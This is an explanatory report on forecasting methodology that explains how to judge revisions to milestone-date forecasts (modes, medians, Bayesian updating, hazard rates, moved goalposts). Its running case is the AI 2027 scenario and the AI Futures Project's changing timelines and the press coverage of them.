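# Revised forecasts of milestone dates: telling an update from a moved goalpost

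## What a milestone forecast says, and what it means to revise one

A milestone forecast estimates when a defined event will happen, such as the first crewed landing on Mars or the first AI system able to do a software engineer's whole job. People who publish such forecasts usually revise the date as new evidence arrives, sometimes within months. Some observers see this as honest learning, while others see it as evasion by a forecaster who was about to be wrong and moved the date later.

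This report returns repeatedly to one dispute of this kind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a dated scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. By November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had changed his date to "around 2030". The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, concluded that American policy rested on a fantasy. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included the change in its list, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo was rolling back his timeline. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates earlier.

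A revised forecast can reflect learning or evasion, depending on what the forecasters originally claimed. Careful forecasters rarely claim that a milestone will arrive on a particular date.

### Dates as distributions

Nobody knows the date of a future invention, so a forecaster assigns probabilities to many dates and to the possibility that the event never happens. This probability distribution is the forecast, and any single year is a summary of it. The forecasting platform Metaculus lets date questions resolve as later than the last date offered. It resolved one about the first flight of a SpaceX booster as "later than 29 March 2022" because no booster had flown by then. The survey of expert opinion in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never".

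An imaginary example shows the arithmetic. On the last day of 2026, someone asks a forecaster when a city will first run its whole bus network for thirty days without human drivers. The forecaster answers with a table.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 15% | 23% |
| 2029 | 12% | 35% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 | 8% | 53% |
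| 2032 | 7% | 60% |
| 2033 | 6% | 66% |
| 2034 | 5% | 71% |
| 2035 | 4% | 75% |
| 2036–2045 | 13% | 88% |
| After 2045 | 7% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | |

The *modal year* is the single most likely year, here 2028. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. Here it falls in 2031, three years after the mode. The two are consistent because the forecaster considers 2028 the most likely year but still sees a 77% chance that it will end without the milestone.

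The gap arises because the distribution is right-skewed, with a hump near the present and a long thin tail of late dates. Milestone forecasts tend to have this shape because an event cannot arrive before today but can easily be decades late. Estimates for ordinary projects are skewed in the same way. One reader of *broad timelines*, an essay on AI timelines by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), described a project whose steps added up to four months, but which would take six after allowing for delays, some of them unforeseeable.

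The *mean date* is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability. It is a poor summary here. It has no finite value if the table includes "never", which has no date. Even without that row, the mean depends on guesses about the far future. If the 2036–2045 arrivals are placed at 2040 and the last 7% at 2070, the mean is about 2034. If that last 7% is placed at 2100 instead, the mean is about 2037, while the mode and the median do not change. Averages taken across forecasters have the same problem. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* covers one group whose median answer for the 50% year was 2048 and whose mean answer was 2092. The mean was later because outliers could only be late.

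The last useful summary is the *probability of arrival by a fixed year*, such as 23% by the end of 2028. Its advantage is that everyone knows in advance which day to check it.

Ord describes Kokotajlo's early-2026 probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks a smart policymaker who understood this would summarize it as having no idea when such AI will arrive, and that this is a better summary than "4 years".

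Comparing two different summaries of a forecast, such as its mode and its median, can make the forecast look revised when it hasn't changed. Suppose the bus forecaster tells one reporter "most likely 2028" and, a year later, tells another "fifty-fifty by 2031". A headline could then report a three-year delay even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same. Something close to this happened to Kokotajlo. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the group's old modal year with a newer median. The forecast had changed, but by less than the headlines suggested. The group concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

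Readers understandably treat a named year as a promise. Ord remarks that most people take it as the moment when they may start complaining. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore advises against reducing a survey to its 50% year and suggests giving at least two points, such as unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

### How much a piece of evidence should move the date

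The rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule. In its handiest form:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

The table gives the driverless network a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, which is odds of 45 to 55. Early in January 2027, a city successfully completes a week-long trial on a single bus line. Beforehand, the forecaster thought such a trial had a 60% chance of success if the network was coming by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance if it was coming later or never. The ratio of 60 to 20 triples the odds to 135 to 55, raising the probability from 45% to 71%. If the trial had failed, the ratio of 40 to 80 would have halved the odds, lowering the probability to 29%.

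If the forecaster rescales the rows through 2030 and the rows after 2030 to match those numbers, keeping the proportions within each block the same, success moves the median from 2031 to 2029 and failure moves it to 2033.

Success moved the probability by 26 points, while failure would have moved it by only 16, because success was the more surprising result. The forecaster's estimates implied a 38% chance of success (60% of 45, plus 20% of 55). A result the forecaster fully expected would not have moved the probability at all.

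Even surprising evidence should change the probability only if it was more surprising on one view than on the other. Had the trial been so easy that the forecaster gave it a 95% chance of success on the early view and 90% on the late one, success would have moved the probability from 45% to 46%. If a freak snowstorm, equally unlikely on both views, closes the line for the week, the probability should not change.

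In November 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI 2027 group, inferred from this that AI itself was causing a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

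One of their methods applied Bayes' rule almost directly. They kept only the simulated futures from their model that matched the speed-up and took the median date, which was February 2027. They also looked for faults in the model, and they were right to, because a result that was very unlikely under the model should change confidence in the model as well as the forecast date. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model, and gives some result a 4% chance if the model is sound and 50% if it is not. If that result occurs, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to about 42%.

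### The terms of the claim

All of this assumes that the event being forecast stays the same. Several things behind a forecast date can change, and it helps to name them separately.

The *milestone* is the defined event whose date the forecaster is predicting. Small differences in its wording can shift the forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two events that a casual reader might take for the same one. The paper also reports that the framing of the question can move answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition is held fixed.

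A *leading indicator* is something observable before the milestone that helps predict when it will come. For the buses, it might be how many times a human has to step in per thousand kilometres. A *threshold* is the level of a measured quantity at which the forecaster assumes the milestone has arrived, such as one intervention per hundred thousand kilometres. The threshold is a guess about how the measurement relates to the event, but people often confuse it with the event itself.

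The AI 2027 group's forecasts show the difference. One of their milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their main leading indicator was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. He had changed his view of what it would take to reach the milestone without changing the milestone itself. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to the milestone.

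*Resolution criteria* are the written rules that decide whether and when a milestone has occurred. They settle, for example, whether a small town counts as a city, or whether an attendant with a brake pedal counts as a driver. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant given the question should be able to say definitively whether the criteria had been met. The platform strongly discourages changes once a question has opened, since people have already made forecasts under the old wording. Loose criteria cause trouble even when everyone means well. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By late 2021 nobody could say who had won, because the parties had not defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant",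 and an arbiter had to decide.

Ord resists making every milestone as precise as possible. He wants to know when AI will change civilisation, because that is the deadline for preparing, and he knows of no precise event that coincides with it. If he used a verifiable substitute, such as AI being able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how the substitute relates to the deadline. The substitute also raises irrelevant questions about the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans on legal grounds. One commenter replied that vague milestones get less useful as they get closer, and that people will argue for years over whether they have passed. Both are right, which is a problem because the milestone worth caring about is often the vague one, which a forecaster can most easily reinterpret later.

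A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition holds. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments halt AI development next spring and the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecast has not failed, because its condition was not met. Metaculus treats its conditional questions this way, annulling them without a score when the condition turns out false. The forecaster has to state the condition from the start, because one added after the date has passed is an excuse.

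### Updates, moved goalposts and mistakes

A *revision* is any change to a published forecast, whatever the cause. An *update* is a revision that follows from new evidence or from correcting an error, and the original claim is still judged on its original terms. *Goalpost-moving* means changing what counts as success after seeing the evidence, so that the original claim is never judged.

Suppose the bus trial fails and two forecasters both move their median from 2031 to 2033. The first leaves the old table in print and accepts whatever score it earns, which makes the revision an update. The second says that "whole bus network" had always included the rural lines and declines to have the old forecast scored, which moves the goalpost.

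People tend to suspect later dates more than earlier ones, since a later date delays the test of the forecast. But a forecaster can also cheat without changing the date, by moving the goalposts so that the milestone is easier to reach. Near the end of 2028, for example, the forecaster might announce that an attendant with a brake pedal was never really a driver, and that the milestone has therefore arrived on time.

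The size of a revision doesn't show whether it is an update or a moved goalpost either. The right size depends on how likely the forecaster thought the evidence was under each view, which outsiders seldom know. Two forecasters who both start at 45% can watch the same successful trial and properly end up at 71% and 46%. The evidence may justify moving a date by several years, and a forecaster who moves it only slightly may still have changed the milestone's definition.

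A revision can also be an honest mistake, which is neither an update nor a moved goalpost. The forecaster might read two news reports of the successful trial, take them for two separate trials and multiply the odds by three twice, arriving at 88% instead of 71%. Correcting that error later would count as an update. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, made a revision that was partly a correction of this kind in July 2025, when he moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project lists corrections to its own model among the reasons.

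None of these labels covers the quality of the original forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, Marcus complained that the logic behind it was thin, and that objection would stand even if the forecasters had handled all later evidence perfectly.

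## Establishing what was forecast, when, and in what terms

To judge a revision, a reader needs both the old forecast and the new one, and the old one is usually harder to find. People remember a title, or a year from a headline, but the forecast itself may be in a footnote, an interview, or a post that its author has since edited. The reader needs to find out who made the forecast, on what day, and for which milestone. They also need to know whether the number was a mode, a median, or the probability of arrival by some year, and what the forecaster assumed about the world.

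If a forecast uses a computer model, the reader should also check whether the number is the model's output or the forecaster's own view. In April 2025, two versions of the AI 2027 group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder". Lifland, a member of the group, had a median of 2030 for the same milestone that month. The AI Futures Project has since explained that his date was later because he put some weight on the model being confused or missing something.

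If two forecasts differ on any of these points, subtracting one year from the other doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind.

### What the authors disclosed in April 2025

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Alexander, who rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging, summarised the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. In it, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by early 2028. If it is misaligned, it could move against humans as early as 2030. The year in the title therefore covers only some of these events.

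Alexander, who subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", then asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. Alexander wrote that they kept the story in 2027 because that year was "still his modal prediction (and because it would be annoying to change)". Others on the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean a roughly one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

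Lifland gave a matching account in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. He said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that median had moved later by the time of publication. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

Kokotajlo originally gave 2027 as his mode and 2028 as his median, and most of his co-authors had later medians. People who followed the subject closely knew this. In the discussion under *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an early response to the scenario, one commenter said that almost nobody associated with it expected events to move as fast as it depicted. Someone replied with a median in the second half of 2028.

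Other readers could easily miss it, because Alexander's statement was on his own blog and the scenario's site had the point in a footnote. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not add a paragraph explaining it near the top of the scenario until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The paragraph said that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

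### Two sets of medians, 2018 to January 2026

On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The group now uses "AGI" to mean *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, or TED-AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It chose the median because it had the most past data for that statistic.

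Kokotajlo's history runs as follows.

| Date of the view | Median | Basis, and the reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Inferred from his 30% chance by 2040 on Metaculus |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About a 50% chance of "the point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His later recollection |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | His later recollection |
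| December 2022 | 2027 | Fell after he joined OpenAI; no further reason |
| November 2023 | 2027 | For the automation of 99% of currently fully remote jobs |
| January 2024 | 2027 | Work starts on the first draft of the scenario |
| February 2024 | 2027 | A 50% chance of AGI in about three years |
| January 2025 | 2027 | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument from benchmarks and the gaps they leave, by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
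| April 2025 | 2028 | No change; for "the intelligence explosion" |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress "somewhat slower" than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | No separate reason; the group had just released a new model |

Lifland's history starts later, and he is frank about what he has forgotten.

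| Date of the view | Median | Basis, and the reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | unknown | He had 2041 for "weakly general AI", and probably a later date for AGI |
| 2021 | 2060 | For "transformative AI"; he thought people in the field leaned towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Has forgotten exactly; probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
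| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Has forgotten; partly time spent among people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early model results, and high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model's early dates for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift", meaning AI assistance that slows people down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |
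| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model's output, moved 1.5 years earlier because he thought its later stages too slow |

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, offers some outside confirmation that Lifland once had a median of around 2031.

The tables are useful, but several entries in Kokotajlo's are about something other than TED-AI. His forecast dropped fastest in 2020, from 2050 to 2030, at the same time as the event being forecast changed from human-level machine intelligence to "the point of no return". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that point separately from the arrival of a capable AI system, alongside other things people mean by "timelines", such as visible takeover by AI and the death of everyone. Kokotajlo may well have thought in 2020 that the two dates were close together, but these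 entries don't show how much of the twenty-year drop was a change of mind and how much was a change of event.

The first two entries are also less precise than they look. A 30% chance by 2040 is compatible with many median dates, depending on how the remaining 70% is spread over later years, and the group put a question mark after 2070.

Recollections can also conflict. In one statement, Kokotajlo said he joined OpenAI in early 2022 with a median of 2029. According to the note for December 2022, he joined late that year, and his median then fell to 2027. Astral Codex Ten dates his hiring to about a year after an August 2021 blog post. The discrepancy hardly matters for the forecast, but it makes it harder to tell whether joining OpenAI changed his mind. A second statement supports the 2027 figure: in February 2025 he wrote that his median had been 2027 since 2022.

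Rounding can also make a forecast appear to move. In its graph of these medians, the group placed any forecast given only as a year at the middle of that year, so "2030" became 2030.5. Kokotajlo's "around 2030" in November 2025 and his "December 2030" two months later therefore appear as a delay of more than five months, though he may only have become more precise rather than changed his mind. Lifland's forecast moves half a year earlier over the same two months, from "2035" to "January 2035", possibly for the same reason.

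The larger movements remain after accounting for all this. By the group's own convention, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years from April 2025 to January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

### The changes of 2026

The group published three sets of revisions in 2026. The April and August posts led with the Automated Coder (AC), which replaces a company's software engineers. The November post led instead with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which replaces the company's researchers as well. The TED-AI milestone is broader still. In the table below, a dash means the post led with other milestones.

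| Published | Forecaster | AC | SAR | TED-AI | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kokotajlo | late 2029 | – | December 2030 | Starting point |
| January | Lifland | early 2032 | – | January 2035 | Starting point |
| 2 April | Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | – | about 1.5 years sooner | Coding agents improved faster than expected |
| 2 April | Lifland | mid-2030 | – | about 1.5 years sooner | The same |
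| 16 August | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | 50% before 2029 | – | Three forecasting methods gave similar dates |
| 16 August | Lifland | January 2030 | – | – | New methods, with an allowance for unknown model errors |
| 16 August | Halstead | January 2029 | – | – | First published forecast |
| 10 November | All authors | – | likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace |

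In the AC column, Kokotajlo's median moved about two years earlier between January and August. Lifland and colleagues described the August part of this shift as timelines that "got slightly shorter", although it moved Kokotajlo's median by more than half a year. Their wording makes more sense given how wide the forecasts were. Kokotajlo's middle 80% for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

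The separate columns matter most for the November forecasts. Kokotajlo's August date, November 2027, was for AC. By the November post by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo had gone from giving SAR, the harder milestone, an even chance before 2029 to thinking it likely within 2027. Someone who saw "2027" both times and missed the change of milestone could conclude that the forecast hadn't moved. The TED-AI figure straddles 50%, so it doesn't clearly show whether the group's median falls before or after the start of 2028.

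The title of that post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", invites a comparison with the scenario. The year is the same in both, but the later claim is much stronger. In April 2025, Kokotajlo thought the intelligence explosion would probably come after 2027, although 2027 was the most likely single year. In November 2026, the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

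An older comparison also involves two different coding milestones. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman coder, and Lifland's median was 2030. By January 2026 the group had switched to AC, and his median was early 2032. The group describes the superhuman coder as "similar but somewhat stronger". A stronger AI should not arrive before a weaker one, so the delay on the original milestone was, if anything, longer than the two dates suggest.

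The conditions took longest to pin down. In August 2026 the group admitted that it had not been very clear whether it was forecasting what would happen, including any government slowdown, or what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Its supplementary materials implied the first, while some of the authors were explicitly assuming the second. The group settled on the second and kept a similar condition in November. A reader can't be sure which question a given author was answering in earlier forecasts. The difference is probably small for dates a year or two away and larger for dates in the 2030s, because governments will have had longer to intervene.

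### How 2027 became 2034

The group released its new forecasting model on 31 December 2025. Within days The Guardian reported, in a story the Irish Examiner also carried, that AI was now expected to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that the new date for superintelligence was 2034.

In this comparison, 2027 was the old mode and 2034 was an *arrival date with median parameters*, the date a model gives when someone sets every input to its median value and runs it once. The 2034 date was neither a mode nor a median. Despite the name, a date calculated this way often differs from the median forecast.

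Suppose a driverless bus network needs two permits, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each permit is two years, so a single run on median parameters gives four years. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, with a median of seven. The combined median is later because it takes into account the possible six-year delays, which a run on median parameters leaves out. In other models the gap can be small, or the run on median parameters can give the later date.

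The model's website opened with a run on Lifland's median parameters rather than Kokotajlo's, as noted at the top left of the page. Lifland's dates were later than Kokotajlo's. For autonomous coding, the "early 2030s" fits Lifland's January median of early 2032 but not Kokotajlo's, which was late 2029.

On this reading the forecast had slipped by seven years, whereas the authors' own medians for AGI had slipped by about two and a half and three and a half years. This comparison is also imperfect, because AGI and superintelligence are different milestones, but the long record of medians exists only for AGI. Even on the newspaper's terms, seven years was too many, because superintelligence arrives around the start of 2028 in the scenario.

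The Guardian's story was far from the worst. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that their timelines had already stretched past 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". A careful reader could have questioned whether "a bit" was consistent with a seven-year change.

Other outlets lost more of the detail. The business magazine Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The scenario has two endings, and humanity dies in only one of them, in 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described 2027 as a "central estimate", which normally means a median or a mean, but it was neither. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent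 AI* (2026), published on 7 January, stated under its headline that the scenario had moved to 2030. A reader that month could therefore find both 2030 and 2034 given as the new date, with no hint that they were answers to different questions.

The AI Futures Project published its correction with the history of medians on 27 January. It objected that Inc, The Guardian and the Daily Mirror had implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. It also said that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with the new model's output on median parameters, and had treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with the new medians that Kokotajlo gave in a tweet. The group called these comparisons wrong but "tricky", because it had given little prominence to its old medians or its new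 mode. It changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's parameters.

When asked whether the group had contacted the journalists about the correction, Lifland replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project post that it had written to every publication's contact address. Only one had answered, and it denied any error in its article.

The newspapers were right that both authors had moved their dates noticeably later. The group had also made the newspapers' mistake an easy one. It had put the mode in the scenario's title, a choice people still argue about, and left the medians in blog posts and tweets. Then it launched a website whose opening page showed one author's settings when the press was mostly interested in another's. Still, a journalist could have gotten the right answer simply by asking Kokotajlo for his old and new medians for the same milestone.

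### Reconstructing a record

Most of these problems come up with any forecaster who publishes online, because forecasters can edit a page years after publishing it. Sometimes they mark the change. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, then added a note raising the figure to about 75% based on data up to July. They left the old figure in place, so readers can see both.

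Other edits are harder to spot. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the scenario and dated it 22 November 2025. It now links to a forecast from 26 January 2026, so someone must have changed the link after that date. When the AI Futures Project settled its condition in August 2026, it edited its supplementary materials to match, and readers who see only the new version won't learn that the old one implied something else.

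Copies on different sites can also differ. In the August 2026 update on the group's blog, Chinese AI models are about seven months behind the leading American ones, but in a forum copy of the update by Lifland and colleagues, the gap is about four months. Saved copies can also be out of date. One copy of the AI Futures Project correction, from March 2026, lacks the note that now directs readers to the April forecasts, so December 2030 looks like Kokotajlo's current view.

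A short checklist covers most of this:

1. Find the earliest dated copy of the forecast, in a web archive if necessary, and compare it with the current page. Save a copy of each, with the date on which you saved it.
2. Name the person who held the view. If the number came from a model, note whose parameters went in and look for that person's own forecast.
3. Copy out the definition of the milestone in force on that date. Don't assume that a familiar label such as "AGI" kept its meaning.
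4. Note whether the number is a mode, a median, a chance by a given year, or a single run on median parameters. If only a chance by a given year survives, leave it in that form instead of guessing a median.
5. Write down the conditions. If the author didn't state any, put "unclear", and don't borrow them from a later post.
6. Give an undated statement the narrowest range of dates that other evidence allows, such as "after the August post and before the new job". Mark recollections as recollections, with the date on which the person made them.
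7. Keep the author's own precision. "Around 2030" and "December 2030" may be the same view.
8. Subtract one date from another only when the forecaster, milestone, statistic and conditions all match. If they don't, report both forecasts in full and leave out the size of the change.

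## How far the date should move when the milestone has simply not arrived

Suppose a forecaster learns nothing for two years except that the milestone has not happened. The forecast date should still move later, because the original forecast included some chance that the milestone would happen in those two years, and it did not.

In the driverless bus example, the median was 2031. If 2027 and 2028 pass with no network and no other news, the forecaster has ruled out years that held 23% of the probability. The remaining rows of the table add up to 77%, so the forecaster divides each by 0.77 to bring the total back to 100%. The chance of arrival in 2029 rises from 12% to about 16%, the chance of "never" from 5% to about 6.5%, and the median moves to early 2033.

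The general formula uses *T* for the arrival date, *s* for today and *t* for some later date:

*P(T > t | T > s) = P(T > t) ÷ P(T > s)*

If the milestone has not arrived by *s*, the chance of still waiting at a later date *t* is the original chance of still waiting at *t* divided by the original chance of still waiting at *s*. The new median is the date at which the original chance of still waiting falls to half its value at *s*. For the buses, that chance was 77% at the end of 2028 and reaches 38.5% early in 2033, which is therefore the new median.

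How far the date should move follows from Bayes' rule, with non-arrival as the evidence. If a forecaster publishes a full distribution, anyone can calculate the shift in advance.

### How the shape of the forecast sets the speed

How fast the forecast date should move depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance that the milestone arrives in the next short interval, given that it has not arrived yet.

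A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate because it does not age. With a hazard rate *h*, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is *e^(−ht)*. After *s* years of waiting, the chance of waiting at least *u* more is *e^(−h(s+u))* / *e^(−hs)* = *e^(−hu)*, which does not depend on *s*. If the rate is 0.1 a year, the median is therefore always 6.9 years away (ln 2 / 0.1). A forecaster who has already waited ten years for a milestone with that hazard rate should still put the median 6.9 years away.

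A uniform forecast behaves differently. Suppose the milestone is certain to arrive between the start of 2026 and the start of 2036, with every moment equally likely. The median is the start of 2031. After three years without arrival, the remaining window runs from the start of 2029 to the start of 2036, and the median is mid-2032. The median date has moved a year and a half later, while the median wait has fallen from five years to three and a half.

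Most milestone forecasts are right-skewed and closer to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. With a median of 5 years and a log standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 1.8 and 13.6 years. The chance of waiting more than two years is 82%, and the chance of waiting more than about 6.3 years is half that, 41%. After two years without arrival, the new median is therefore about 6.3 years from the original forecast.

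| Years waited | Median, in years from the start | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 28.3 | 8.3 |

The remaining wait in the forecast shrinks for nearly two years and then grows. Someone who said "five years" at the start would say "eight more years" two decades later, even if the only bad news was the wait itself. The original forecast gave only an 8% chance of waiting that long.

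In all these cases, the median date moves at a speed equal to today's hazard rate divided by the hazard rate at the median date. Each day that passes lowers the chance of still waiting by a percentage set by today's hazard. The median must move far enough to lower the chance of still waiting at that date by the same percentage, so it moves farther if the hazard there is lower. Under a constant hazard, the ratio is 1. In the uniform case, the hazard at the median date is always twice today's, so the date moves half a year per year. If the milestone cannot arrive yet, the ratio is zero and the date should stay where it is.

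### When the milestone may never arrive

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied a problem with the same mathematics. You are looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in one of your desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that he left it somewhere else. You open the drawers one at a time.

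| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

One student solved the problem by imagining ten equally likely places for the letter, eight of them drawers in the desk and two elsewhere. Each drawer found empty rules out one place in the desk and none elsewhere. The chance of finding the letter in the desk therefore falls, while the chance of finding it in the next drawer rises.

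Suppose a forecaster initially gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next eight years and a 20% chance of never arriving. The median arrival date is in the fifth year. After six years without the milestone, the median moves to the eighth year. After seven, there is no median date, because the chance that the milestone never arrives has risen to 67%. But the chance that it arrives in the coming year has also risen, to 33%, its highest level so far. The forecaster can therefore correctly say both that the milestone will probably never arrive and that it is more likely than ever to arrive within a year.

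People find this hard. Falk and colleagues tested 61 students. Only 12 got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of numbers. Many held one figure fixed. One insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" Others kept each drawer's chance at 10% and subtracted the empty drawers from 80%, which leaves 10% after seven empty drawers instead of 33%. A forecaster makes the same mistake by crossing out the years that have passed and leaving the other rows of the table unchanged.

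The chance of success on the next try can also fall. Falk and colleagues consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and picks one at random each time. If the letter is in the desk, she has the same one-in-eight chance of finding it on every try, which is a constant hazard. After eight failures, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 58%, and the chance of finding it on the next try from 10% to 7%. Her median forecast for finding it goes from eight tries away to fifteen. So if a forecaster believes in a constant hazard but has any doubt that the milestone is possible, the forecast date should move later by more than the time that has passed.

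### Steady drift and rare jumps

This seems to conflict with the common idea that if you can predict your forecast will be lower next year, you should lower it now. By that logic, a good forecaster's revisions should be as likely to go up as down, and a series of moves in one direction is a sign of bad reasoning. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this ideal a "random epistemic walk".

Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that this is too strict. A rational forecast has to equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts that might replace it. It can still be more likely to move one way than the other, because a large chance of a small move one way can balance a small chance of a large move the other way.

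The bus table shows this for the question "Will the network arrive by the end of 2030?" The forecast starts at 45%. There is an 8% chance that the network arrives in 2027, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 92% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 40%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 45%. If the network keeps failing to arrive, the forecast falls to 29% a year later, then 15%, then zero. The forecaster could have said at the start that this steady decline was the most likely path, with a probability of 55%, but starting lower to save time would have been a mistake.

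Lewis thinks the pattern extends well beyond questions with deadlines. In January 2022, Emmanuel Macron was about a 60% favourite to win re-election as French president. If he was the favourite, the next piece of news was also more likely to be good for him than bad. Lewis imagines good news raising the forecast to 63% and bad news lowering it to 54%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 60% if good news is twice as likely. A forecaster would then usually move upwards, and each step would still be justified, because the forecaster had expected good news but not yet received it.

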